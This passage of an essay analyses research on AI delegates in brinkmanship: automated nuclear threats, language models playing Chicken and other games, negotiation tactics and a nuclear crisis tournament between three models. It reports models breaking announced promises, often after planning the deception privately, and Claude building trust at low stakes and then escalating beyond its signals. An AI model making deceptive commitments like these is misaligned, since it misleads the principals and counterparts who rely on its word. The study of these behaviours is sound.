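| Perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO attacked | Up 12.3 points | Up more than 13 points | No change (about 39% either way) |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower | No significant change | Support for defiance down about 9 points |
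| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use if NATO held back | Up more than 13 points | Higher | No significant change |

The effect on willingness to yield was modest. In the first study, the share who strongly opposed defying Putin rose from 10.9% to 20%, but 42% to 47% of respondents supported defiance in each version. Among the MPs, a drop of nine points amounts to about ten people.

Automation also made accidental nuclear use seem more likely, which complicates the case for it. In the first study, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 points if NATO attacked and by about 13 points if it did not. On those averages, holding back reduced the perceived risk no more under an automated threat than under an ordinary one. This resembles the problem McManus found with madness, since the threat became more believable but safety after complying became less so. Respondents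 still became less willing to defy Putin, perhaps because they reacted to the overall danger rather than to how much of it they could avoid.

The MPs' responses are harder to explain. They were less willing to defy an automated threat, even though they did not think it made deliberate or accidental nuclear use more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. The MPs may also have thought that voters would more easily forgive a retreat if the threat was unprecedented. Those who saw both versions may have guessed what the researchers were comparing and answered accordingly, though Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that finds this design reliable.

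People were randomly assigned which version they read, or which they read first, so the differences are probably due to the wording. Whether they would appear in a real crisis is less clear. Respondents lost nothing by giving a brave answer, and they had no advisers, allies or time to investigate. They also knew from the scenario that the system was switched on. A real government would have to find that out, which Schwartz and Horowitz expect to be very difficult. The state making the threat might be bluffing, and it would be unlikely to share the system's code because that might reveal a weakness. Schwartz and Horowitz think even an uncertain claim might make an opponent more cautious, but the experiments did not vary how certain the claim was.

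### From human targets to AI delegates

McManus's reasoning about promises should also apply to an AI delegate, because it doesn't depend on fear or any other emotion. A delegate that considered only whether the threat was believable would make a mistake that some human targets seem to have avoided.

A delegate may lack other influences that act on human targets. Eisenhower stood firm partly to protect America's reputation, and MPs have to justify a retreat to voters. A delegate will take such concerns into account only if its instructions or training make it do so. Without them it might give way sooner than a government would, though it might also lack the pride that makes people refuse a sensible compromise.

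People also had longer to judge their opponents. American officials watched Khrushchev for several years before many decided his outbursts were an act, and they could compare impressions with other diplomats. An AI delegate might have to judge an opponent from the messages in a single negotiation. It could know far more about an opponent's past than any one diplomat, but a firm or government it had never dealt with could present whatever character it liked.

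The experiments on automation tested threats made by machines, so they provide little evidence about how a machine would respond to a threat. One explanation for the MPs' answers is that people cannot reason with a computer as they would with a person. This may not unsettle an AI delegate, which might even believe an automated threat more readily than a human one if it could read the other system's code.

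The effects are also averages over many people, most of whom did not change their minds. An opponent facing a parliament has to persuade enough of its members. But if the same delegate bargains in thousands of disputes, an opponent who finds a threat that works once may be able to use it in all of them.

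## Language models in payoff games and price negotiations

Researchers can test an AI delegate more directly than a head of government, because they can give a language model a game with known payoffs, choose its opponent and repeat the contest hundreds of times. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 do this with Chicken or closely related games.

### How models play Chicken

The largest collection of Chicken games is in *GT-HarmBench*, by Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026). They had a language model write 379 stories that were based on a catalogue of AI risks and had the payoff structure of Chicken. Fifteen models then read each story from both sides and recommended an action for each side, so every model in effect played against itself.

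The main score is the share of stories in which a model's two recommendations gave the highest total payoff. In Chicken, this usually means both sides swerve. The table compares some of the scores with those for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both do worse if both are selfish than if both cooperate.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
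|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 79% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27% | 36% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 77% |

DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro nearly always fail to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma but do well in Chicken. Cobben and colleagues think the catastrophic payoff for mutual aggression deters the models from being aggressive. If so, the models hold back to avoid that payoff rather than because they generally prefer to cooperate, and an opponent who seems certain to stand firm could exploit this.

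These scores are not exact rates of swerving, because in a third of the stories the total is the same when one side yields as when both swerve, and in another 6% it is higher. A score of 77% therefore includes some cases in which one side stood firm and won.

The way a dispute is described also affects the models' choices. When the researchers added numerical payoffs to the stories, the average score in Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma fell by 10.6 percentage points. Most of the drop came from the GPT-5 family and three other models, while the scores of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o hardly changed. An opponent might therefore make some delegates more aggressive by presenting the dispute as a table of gains and losses.

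A model that crashes in these stories loses nothing, and it might behave differently if it thinks it is being tested. Cobben and colleagues had another model check the reasoning records for signs that a model thought this, and it found them in only 0.34% of the records. A bigger limitation is that newer generations have since replaced the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 3 families, and even closely related models can play very differently.

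In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) paired ten models, each small enough to run on a workstation, for 300 rounds of Chicken per pairing, without messages or memory of earlier rounds. IBM's Granite 4.1 model with 8 billion parameters stood firm in 96% of rounds, while the versions with 3 billion and 30 billion parameters never did. A principal who switched from the smallest version to the middle one would therefore replace a delegate that always yields with one that almost never does.

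The two Granite models that always swerved had the highest average payoffs, 87.5 and 87.3 on a scale from 0 to 100. The model that nearly always stood firm averaged 69.6. Swerving scored well because the group included several bold players. But an opponent that knew it was facing one of the two models that always swerved could stand firm every time and win without risk. Their high averages don't reflect this weakness because their opponents did not know which model they were playing.

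Mammadli and colleagues also measured how much it helps to know which model one is facing. A program that knew this, and chose one of the ten to play against it, averaged 88.9 in Chicken, compared with 87.4 for a program that had to learn from its own results. The gap is small, but both programs also considered running costs, and the second had 300 rounds to learn which choices worked best.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes opponents that follow fixed rules, which makes the models easier to compare because they all face the same opponents. In that study, models from different providers and generations resembled each other more in competition than in cooperation.

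### Promises to yield

Promises to yield made crashes more likely in Cobben and colleagues' tests of six models. Both sides stood firm in 6% of Chicken games when the story included neither messages nor a contract, in 26% when it added an exchange of non-binding messages, and in 38% when it added a contract.

The models often went straight when told that the other side would swerve. This is the best reply to a player who swerves, but if both sides are told this and act on it, they crash. With the payoffs used earlier, every outcome other than a crash averages 0 across the two players, so they lose an average of 0.6 each at a crash rate of 6% and 3.8 each at a rate of 38%. Two players who randomized would lose only 0.1 each.

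These contracts were only text added to the story, and the models could still choose either action. A contract that forced one side to swerve would have ruled out a crash. The result therefore concerns promises that a delegate believes but nobody enforces.

Agents that write their own promises can have the same problem. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play ten-round games. In each round, each agent privately wrote a plan, announced an action to the others and then chose what to do. One of the games, the volunteer's dilemma, is like Chicken with five players. A volunteer gets 0, and everyone else gets 1 if at least one agent volunteers. If nobody does, everyone loses 5.

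In the first round, groups made up entirely of Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick agents lost 5 points per agent in all 20 trials of each model, because no agent volunteered. Just beforehand, 60% of the Claude agents and 98% of the Llama agents had announced that they would. Each agent could hear the others' promises and had a reason to leave the job to them.

Later rounds went better, but disasters, in which nobody volunteered, remained common. The average payoffs over all ten rounds imply that disasters occurred in 28% to 38% of rounds among Claude agents, 15% to 26% among GPT-5.2 agents and 8% to 20% among Llama agents. If all five players randomized as in the symmetric equilibrium, nobody would volunteer in about 11% of rounds.

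Models can also make threats in these games. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) includes a transcript of a three-player version of Chicken in which the players can chat. Two players who both swerve get 6 each, while one who goes straight against a swerving player gets 7 and leaves the other with 2. After one player took the lead by going straight, another warned that it and the third player "will both go straight against you unless you commit to leave fully". Having an ally makes this threat more frightening because the target could crash twice in one round. But the threat was only a chat message, and carrying it out against a target who ignored it would have hurt both allies too.

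### Broken promises and who loses by them

Shi and colleagues tested three models in six games. The table shows how often an agent's action differed from its announcement when all five agents were the same model.

| Game | The conflict | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | Splitting the bill equally rewards expensive orders | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol bar | The bar is only fun if under half the group goes | 49% | 37% | 99% |
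| Tragedy of the commons | A lake collapses if the total catch is too big | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | One player must give up a gain or all lose | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Public goods | Each gains by letting others pay into a shared pool | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Weakest link | Effort is costly and the lowest effort sets the reward | 15% | 0% | 25% |

No model was honest or dishonest in every game, so a delegate's record in one type of dispute is weak evidence of whether its promises are credible in another. Behaviour also changed with experience. Claude agents broke every promise in the first round of the diner's dilemma and 6% in the second.

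In the games with the most broken promises, agents had usually written down the deception in their private plans. In the volunteer's dilemma, however, GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5% of its broken promises. It usually announced the action it intended to take and then chose a different one after hearing the others, so an opponent who had seen its private plan would still have predicted the wrong action.

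Agents can break a promise without hurting anyone. In the diner's dilemma, all five Llama agents usually announced an expensive meal and then ordered a cheap one, which gave each of them about 3 points a round, compared with only 2 for the GPT agents, which usually ordered expensive meals.

Llama did much worse when it was the only Llama agent in the group. With four GPT agents it averaged 0.82 a round, while they averaged 2.37. With four Claude agents it averaged 0.02, while they averaged 2.62. Llama tended to order a cheap meal when the others announced that they would, but the others ordered expensive ones regardless of what Llama announced. Speaking last made Llama's result worse, even though it had heard all the other announcements by then. Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama, unlike the other two models, treated announcements as commitments.

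A Claude agent in the same seat among four GPT agents averaged 2.00, as did a GPT agent among four Claude agents, so Llama's loss did not come from a weak position. The principal's choice of delegate made a difference of more than a point a round. GPT and Claude may not have been deliberately exploiting Llama, because they also made false promises to agents of their own kind. But an opponent who knew that Llama trusted announcements would have good reason to make false promises on purpose.

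The pattern was not completely consistent. When two Llama agents joined three GPT agents, the Llama agents scored 4.38 points and the GPT agents about 1.53. Shi and colleagues also describe the differences in the El Farol game as minimal, but in their full results a Claude agent averaged 7.40 among four Llama agents who averaged 0.04. The Llama agents nearly always stayed at home, which left the bar free for Claude. This was not exploitation in the sense used here, because Llama agents did no better without Claude, getting only 0.01 when they played among themselves.

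These results come from games played for points, in which announcements were not enforced. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven models and 50 people in 24 games, each played with and without communication. The best models could outscore people, but people were more consistent in what they did, thought and said. Some models acted cooperatively while reasoning opportunistically. A delegate that judged such an opponent by its first few moves might trust it just before cheating became worthwhile.

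### Training an opponent to yield

So far, the opponent has taken the delegate's policy as given. In opponent shaping, one learning agent behaves in a way that changes what another agent learns.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, had two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, play repeated games of Chicken, each 20 rounds long. At first both were ordinary learners that adjusted after every game to increase their own payoffs. In each training run, the copies settled into one going straight and the other swerving. Either could end up losing, so each averaged 2.00 points a round over ten runs.

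The researchers then turned one player into a shaper, which adjusted its play only after each series of five games, based on its total payoff from the series. This allowed it to learn that standing firm early could earn it more points later, once the opponent had adapted. It also saw a running count of past outcomes. The shaper soon stopped swerving, and the other player learned to yield. In tests after training, the shaper averaged 2.98 points a round and its opponent 1.01. An ordinary learner with a similar summary of past outcomes did not get the same result, so seeing more of the history did not explain the shaper's advantage.

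An opponent that started out bold, swerving only about a quarter of the time, did hardly any better, ending with an average of 1.05. The shaper's behaviour works like throwing out the steering wheel, except that the opponent finds out from experience. The opponent loses because the way it learned made it profitable for the shaper to become so stubborn.

The experiment used one small model that could choose only between two moves and could not send messages. The method also needed an opponent that kept learning during the contest, so it would not work on a delegate with fixed training. However, Garcia Segura and colleagues point out that developers may train future agents on data from their interactions. A company that retrained its delegate on past negotiations might then teach it to give in to the customers who had been most stubborn.

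Training alone can also teach a model to yield. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2025) describes a method for training a larger Gemma model to play games that include Chicken. In one type of training question, the model is given the other player's choice and must decide how to respond. It is rewarded if its answer fits a chosen solution, such as a Nash equilibrium. In Chicken, such training would reward a delegate for giving way to anyone who has visibly committed to standing firm, the weakness that a precommitment exploits.

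### The security dilemma

Fear of a crash makes a player yield in Chicken, but fear of being attacked can make a player in a security dilemma attack first. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini in a security dilemma game.

In each period, two agents choose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. An agent does best by attacking while the other does nothing. Peace is second best, mutual attack is third, and being attacked while doing nothing is worst. This is the same ranking as in the prisoner's dilemma and differs from Chicken, where mutual attack is the worst outcome.

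The game lasts up to ten periods, but in the basic version the agents do not know this. Chupilkin changed one feature at a time by adding a third agent, telling the agents that there would be exactly ten periods, or letting them send public messages. Each of the four models played each version 20 times, which gave 80 games per version.

| Version | Games that ended in war | One agent attacked | Two or more attacked |
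|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 52 (65%) | 25 | 27 |
| Third agent | 65 (81.3%) | 14 | 51 |
| Known end | 80 (100%) | 28 | 52 |
| Public messages | 34 (42.5%) | 27 | 7 |

Adding a third agent made war 16.3 percentage points more likely, partly because there was one more agent that could attack. In the basic two-agent game, Sonnet started no wars, while the other three models had 52 wars in 60 games. If those three models' agents had attacked independently at the same rate in groups of three, about 57 of their 60 games would have ended in war, and 59 did. The clearest change was in Sonnet, which went from no wars to six in 20 games. The 16.3-point increase is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a third player makes every model more aggressive.

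When the agents knew when the game would end, war broke out in every game, including all of Sonnet's. Sixty of the 80 wars began in the first period. Some agents reasoned backwards from the last period, where attacking is best, and concluded that keeping the peace in any earlier period would bring no later benefit. This reasoning doesn't carry over to Chicken, where attacking in the last round is not the best choice if the other side is going to stand firm, so a deadline doesn't settle which side will yield.

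Messages reduced the number of wars by 18. The number of games in which both agents attacked fell from 27 to 7, while one-sided attacks rose slightly, from 25 to 27. Messages therefore made war less common, but they did not make an agent that kept the peace any less likely to be attacked.

Messages prevent wars here but cause crashes in Chicken, probably because the players fear different things. An agent in a security dilemma may attack because it expects to be attacked, so a promise of peace removes a reason to fight. A player in Chicken swerves for fear that the other side will stand firm, so a promise to yield removes its reason to swerve. The security game also continues after a peaceful period, which gives agents a reason to keep their word.

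Some GPT-5 agents used their messages to propose a rule that neither player would attack without announcing it one period ahead. In another game, a GPT-5 agent answered a peaceful proposal by saying it was attacking immediately. Across all versions, 96.3% of GPT-5's games ended in war, compared with 32.5% of Sonnet's. Each model played only against itself, so these figures don't show how Sonnet would have fared against GPT-5.

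### Bargaining over price

In a price negotiation, the shared disaster is a lost deal. A buyer who refuses to go above a certain price makes that outcome more likely. A buyer who pleads with the seller or insults them may get a better price without changing the chance of losing the deal, provided the buyer would still accept the same deals as before.

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi et al., 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, an early test of bargaining tactics in which models haggled over prices, traded resources and divided money. Pretending to be desperate raised a model's payoff by about 20% against GPT-4. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the size of the effect may not apply to current models. The result does show that an AI agent negotiating for someone can lose money to an opponent that feigns desperation, even though sounding desperate gives the opponent no new power to do harm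 and, if anything, suggests that it needs a deal badly.

In a larger experiment, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT held an international competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators. Their 2025 paper, *Advancing AI Negotiations*, analyses more than 100,000 negotiations between these agents. Warm agents did well overall, and agents that showed friendly habits, such as expressing gratitude and asking questions, tended to reach more deals. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming a large share for themselves.

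The competition cannot fully separate the effects of tone and firmness, because contestants wrote both into the same instructions. Someone who tells an agent to sound dominant may also tell it to make fewer concessions. An experiment could separate the two by keeping an agent's price limit and pattern of concessions fixed while changing only its wording. It would also have to count failed deals. If every negotiation would otherwise succeed, a tactic that gains 20% more from each completed deal earns less overall once it makes more than one deal in six fail.

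Tone plays no part in one of Mammadli and colleagues' games, where two firms choose how much to produce, as in the earlier example from Fershtman and Judd. The Llama and Qwen models competed aggressively, while most Granite and Mistral models held back, which would have benefited both firms if both had done it. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest average payoff, at 48.9 on a scale from 0 to 100. The three Granite models averaged between 7.8 and 26.0.

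Here the aggressive firm was not bluffing, since its extra output lowered the price that both firms received. Restraint by the other firm made that extra output more profitable. Results from Chicken would not have reliably predicted the winner. Llama 3.3 70B had one of the lowest payoffs in Chicken, and the smallest Granite model had the highest.

### Risk that builds up over time

A single round of Chicken doesn't show how a delegate handles a risk that grows in small steps.

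*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) comes closer with a game about a race to develop AI. In each round, players choose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice always brings faster progress and a higher immediate payoff, but raises the chance that the eventual winner will suffer a setback. The best choice can therefore depend on the size of the risk, what has already happened and what the other player is likely to do.

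An earlier theoretical model predicts that players will adapt to the level of risk. When the maximum chance of a setback is 10%, the most common strategy is to always choose the unsafe option. At 60%, it is to start unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90%, to start safe and then copy. The language models tended towards extreme policies, while human players varied more. An opponent can easily recognize an extreme policy, and can also easily plan around it if it hardly responds to the opponent's choices.

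Unlike in brinkmanship, only a winner or joint winner of the race can suffer the setback, so a player who falls behind is safe from it.

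## A nuclear crisis tournament between three language models

Most of the games in the previous section gave each model a choice between two moves. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, put models in a longer contest where they could escalate gradually, announce one thing and do another, and remember what their rivals had done. In his study, *AI Arms and Influence*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 crises and 329 turns. The tournament shows how bolder agents can beat a restrained rival but can also lose by relying on its restraint.

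### How the tournament worked

Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. One side led State Alpha, which was always the aggressor and had more nuclear warheads. The other led State Beta, which had a far larger army.

On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, and then chose a public signal declaring what it would do and a private action that it actually took. Both sides chose at the same time, and neither saw the other's signal until the turn was over. A signal therefore couldn't change the rival's move on that turn and could only affect the sender's reputation later. Each model saw its rival's signals and actions from the last five turns, along with a slowly fading record of any nuclear action that had gone far beyond its signal.

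The models picked their actions from an escalation ladder with 30 rungs, eight of which were concessions. Payne gave each rung a number for scoring but showed the models only verbal descriptions, so they had to judge how far apart two rungs were. The table lists the rungs that matter most in the discussion below.

| Rung | Hidden score |
|---|---|
| Complete surrender | −95 |
| Return to pre-crisis positions | 0 |
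| All-out conventional war | 100 |
| Announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration | 125 |
| Nuclear demonstration, such as a test explosion | 250 |
| Limited nuclear strike on a military target | 450 |
| Several tactical nuclear strikes | 725 |
| Threat to destroy major cities | 850 |
| Final warning before a strategic strike | 950 |
| All-out nuclear war | 1,000 |

The side with the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game outright. If time ran out first, the side with more territory won. Fighting also wore down both sides' forces. For example, if both launched limited nuclear strikes, each lost about 23% of its conventional strength that turn.

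These rules differ from brinkmanship in two important ways. A nuclear threat gained territory whether or not it intimidated the opponent, although threats against cities counted for less until one side had used a nuclear weapon. The rules treated the outcome as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, which never happened. Boldness was therefore much safer than in Chicken. Uncrowned Armory reported that Edward Geist, a RAND Corporation researcher, suggested the findings might reflect the structure of the simulation rather than the models' own tendencies.

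Payne also added accidents. Every action at or above the first nuclear rung carried a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of one, depending on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. An accident moved the chosen action up one to three rungs. The side that had the accident learned that the escalation was unintended, but its rival saw only the higher action.

### Restraint that rivals could rely on

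Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. The table leaves out the three games that models played against themselves.

| Pairing | Open-ended games | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude – GPT-5.2 | 3–0 | 0–3 |
| Claude – Gemini | 3–0 | 2–1 |
| Gemini – GPT-5.2 | 1–0 | 2–3 |

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models. It announced mild actions and usually carried them out. Its highest rung in an open-ended game was typically the forward deployment of nuclear weapons (a score of 175), while Claude typically reached the threat to destroy cities. According to *Shall we play a game?*, Payne's (2026) own summary for general readers, opponents learned to trust this passivity and escalated beyond the point where GPT-5.2 would follow.

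GPT-5.2 often understood what was happening. In one game it lost, it wrote that Claude was probably "interpreting restraint as weakness", and then held back anyway. It also tended to underestimate its rivals' aggression, and their actions were on average 43 points higher than it had forecast. Claude's forecasts had almost no bias.

The same restraint worked well when both sides shared it. GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself in a scenario about keeping allies' trust, and for 40 turns neither side went further than announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. One side finished 0.48 points ahead. The game was the only one of the 21 without a nuclear strike. When GPT-5.2 played Claude in the same scenario, the crisis escalated to a nuclear attack on a homeland base, and GPT-5.2 lost within 19 turns.

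GPT-5.2 clearly lost games because of its policy, but it is less clear how much of this was due to exploitation, which here requires a rival to change its behaviour because it knows the policy. Claude's written reasoning suggests that it changed its behaviour in this way, since it described GPT-5.2 as having "bluffed on nuclear posturing twice" and saw an opportunity. However, Claude also won all three of its open-ended games against Gemini, which was not at all passive, so it may have beaten GPT-5.2 by playing as it always did. Payne could have distinguished between these explanations by hiding GPT-5.2's record from Claude in some games.

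King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) emphasizes that willingness to escalate often mattered more than capability. The scoring partly guaranteed this result, because territory went to whichever model chose the higher rung on the escalation ladder, and models earned nothing for weapons they didn't use.

### A reversal under deadlines

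In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 won six out of eight, including all three against Claude. Its average action rose from 78 points to 200, and it used nuclear weapons in every game. The other two models' averages hardly changed. Claude's went from 187 to 198 and Gemini's from 183 to 180.

In one of these games, two states were competing for mineral deposits, and whichever held more territory after turn 15 would get all of them. GPT-5.2 was behind on turn 15 and noted that there was "no future turn to recover". It called nuclear use extremely dangerous but judged the alternative to be certain defeat. It launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

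Claude lost a 12-turn standoff over a disputed territory in a similar way. By turn 11 it was 3.98 points ahead, about one point short of an outright win. GPT-5.2 had recently made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, and Claude took this as a sign that "their resolve may be cracking". Claude also considered that desperation might overcome GPT-5.2's restraint, but it forecast only a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won outright, a swing of nearly nine points.

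Claude had treated GPT-5.2's restraint as a fixed trait, but it also depended on the situation. GPT-5.2 could hold back and hope to recover later while there were turns left, but near the deadline, holding back meant losing. Claude would have made a better forecast by considering what GPT-5.2 still had to lose instead of relying on GPT-5.2's past behaviour. An opponent could deliberately build up a record of restraint to encourage this mistake. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 did so or whether the deadline changed its behaviour.

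Gemini made the same error twice. In one game, it warned that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike but still forecast only a threat, and GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning. In the other, it expected GPT-5.2 to fight with conventional forces because Gemini's nuclear superiority would deter it, but GPT-5.2 chose several tactical strikes. In both games, an accident turned GPT-5.2's choice into all-out war.

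The reversal rests on only twelve games, six of which GPT-5.2 lost. If deadlines made no difference, there would be about a 3% chance that those six losses would include all four open-ended games. That is suggestive, but the calculation treats the games as independent and ignores the many other patterns Payne might have noticed. Claude's decline from six wins in six games to two in six adds little evidence, because three of its four losses were to GPT-5.2.

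A more serious problem is that the deadline scenarios also had different stories from the open-ended ones. The open-ended scenarios were mostly about credibility with allies and a shift in power between the two states. In one deadline scenario, each leader read that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, each leader read that defeat would mean the end of the government and that "all options must be considered". GPT-5.2 may have responded to these statements rather than to the deadline. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the two.

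The wording of the general instructions may matter too. In nick238's *Shall we play a game?*, a discussion thread about the study, a commenter quoted a complaint that the instructions in the deadline version included a statement that nuclear options "could be important strategic tools" when vital interests were at stake. If the open-ended version lacked this statement, the two sets of games differed in yet another way.

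A closer comparison, within the mineral scenario, supports the deadline explanation. According to footnotes in *AI Arms and Influence*, GPT-5.2 played its only open-ended game against Gemini in this scenario. The game reached turn 40 without an enforced deadline, and GPT-5.2 lost. When Payne enforced the deadline, GPT-5.2 won both of its games in the scenario. But the comparison includes only one open-ended game, and an appendix to the paper does not list the mineral scenario among the open-ended ones.

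Whatever triggered the change, a principal who had tested GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have concluded that it almost never used nuclear weapons, and might then have deployed it in conditions like those of the other games, where it used them every time.

### Claude's two kinds of signal

Claude's record of signals could also mislead an opponent. Its actions that scored below 200 matched its signals 84% of the time. Those between 200 and 500 were more aggressive than its signals in 70% of cases, and those above 500 in 60%. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust while the stakes were low and using it once they rose. Claude described something similar when planning a sudden nuclear escalation, writing that its rivals "likely expect continued restraint based on my previous responses".

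The percentages probably make the pattern look cleaner than it was. Payne counts an action as matching if it is within 50 points of the signal, but the lower rungs are about 10 points apart, while those at the top are usually 100 or more apart. A model that signals artillery exchanges on the border and then starts an all-out conventional war counts as matching, while one that signals a nuclear demonstration and goes one rung higher does not. A model that was equally careless at every level would therefore seem more honest at the bottom of the ladder.

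Grouping the results by the action taken has a similar effect. When an action is near the top of the ladder, the model could have announced only a few higher rungs, so most mismatches have to be cases where the action exceeded the signal. Grouping the results by what Claude announced would be a better way to test whether its signals became less reliable as a crisis grew.

Payne was surprised by how easily the models grasped the potential of deception, according to *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (Axios, 2026). The format made deception easy because the models gave a signal and chose an action separately on every turn. *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, a critical blog post, objects that such claims treat responses to a structured role-play as findings about AI. The objection has some force, but the format cannot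 explain why the models used it so differently. Claude's actions exceeded its signals more often than they fell short of them (17.8% against 10.5%), while GPT-5.2's fell short more often than they exceeded them (14.8% against 9.9%).

A delegate that judges an opponent's credibility by an average can miss the cases that matter. Claude's actions matched its signals 72% of the time overall, but an opponent who relied on that figure in the nuclear part of the ladder would have expected far milder actions than Claude took.

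### Gemini's cultivated unpredictability

Gemini tried something close to the madman theory. In one game it wrote, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." It mentioned unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns, compared with 14% for Claude and none for GPT-5.2. Its actions matched its signals only half the time, and when they didn't, it was about as likely to do less than it had announced as more.

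It won four of its twelve games against other models, the worst record of the three. Its rivals also rated its signals "not credible" most often, 21% of the time, compared with 8% for Claude and 9% for GPT-5.2.

This is only weak evidence against seeming mad as a strategy. Gemini's forecasts were also the least accurate, missing by 149 points on average, compared with 85 for Claude and 97 for GPT-5.2, so it may have lost because it misjudged its opponents rather than because they distrusted it. And a reputation for madness is supposed to work by making the other side concede, which no model did in this tournament.

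Some of the unpredictability also came from the prompts. Payne gave each state a leader with a fixed personality. Alpha's leader was cautious and deliberate, while Beta's was "unpredictable", with a decision-making style described as "intuitive with bravado". The model playing Alpha received an intelligence report that called Beta's leader erratic. Gemini repeated the bravado phrase when describing itself. When Claude led Beta, it referred to its "unpredictable reputation" on the first turn, before it had done anything. When GPT-5.2 called Gemini erratic on turn 3 of a game, it cited the leadership profile.

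Payne replies that every model led both states and kept its own style in each, so the profiles are unlikely to explain everything. The evidence would be more convincing if it compared how often Gemini's actions matched its signals as Alpha and as Beta, or if the same model played the same state with a different profile.

### Threats without concessions

Opponents rarely backed down under nuclear pressure. Payne examined 268 nuclear-level actions that were followed by another turn, and opponents de-escalated after 25% of them. This figure includes steps as mild as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, although Payne's summary links it to actual strikes. The share after strikes was lower, at 18% in the paper's main text and 14% (4 of 28 cases) in an appendix.

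These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. Nuclear pressure made no difference if opponents also de-escalated after a quarter of conventional attacks, but it had a considerable effect if they did so after only 5%. The count of strikes also leaves out those that ended the game, since the opponent had no later turn to respond. Most games ended in an outright win, so the strikes that worked best are probably missing.

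Explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that" had about the same record. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these and Claude made 34. Opponents de-escalated after 27% of GPT-5.2's threats and 29% of Claude's, even though GPT-5.2 failed to back its threats with action much more often. The models discussed each other's credibility at length, but in these figures credibility had little effect on whether they de-escalated on the next turn.

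None of the models chose any of the eight concessions in roughly 650 decisions, even when they were losing badly. The mildest action they took was a return to pre-crisis positions, which they chose 45 times. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming. He suggests that training may make it easier for models to learn escalation than capitulation, or that they treat any concession as a disaster for their reputation.

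A simpler explanation is that a model had no reason to concede if it followed its instructions and understood the scoring. A concession gave up ground and brought nothing in return, because the game had no way to reach a settlement like the one that ended the Cuban missile crisis. The scenarios also included warnings against giving way. According to the one about allies, appearing weak would set off a "cascade of defections" to the rival.

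The tournament is therefore a poor test of whether these models would accept a reasonable compromise, or whether a reckless or committed opponent could frighten them into yielding. GPT-5.2 lost ground in the open-ended games because it stayed on lower rungs than its rivals, which is a different weakness from giving in to a threat.

No people played the game, so it isn't clear how unusual the models' behaviour was. Human players might also use nuclear weapons freely in a game that rewards the higher rung and hurts nobody. Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that language models playing wargames provide data about language models, not about how people behave in a nuclear crisis. That limits what the tournament can add to theories of human conflict, but it matters less here because the question is how an AI delegate behaves.

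The most widely reported result, that 95% of games involved a nuclear strike, also depends on how one counts. A game counts if either side used a nuclear weapon even once. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that each model chose a strike or anything higher on the ladder in at most about 11% of its actions.

### Accidents mistaken for intent

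Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games and on 46 turns in all. A side that takes ten nuclear-level actions, each with a 10% chance of an accident, has a 65% chance of at least one.

No model told its rival that an escalation had been accidental, although each could make a public statement every turn and the prompts invited it to consider doing so. The rivals assumed the accidents were deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 concluded that its opponent had "a consistent escalation bias". Payne compares this to the fundamental attribution error, the human tendency to explain what others do by their character rather than their circumstances.

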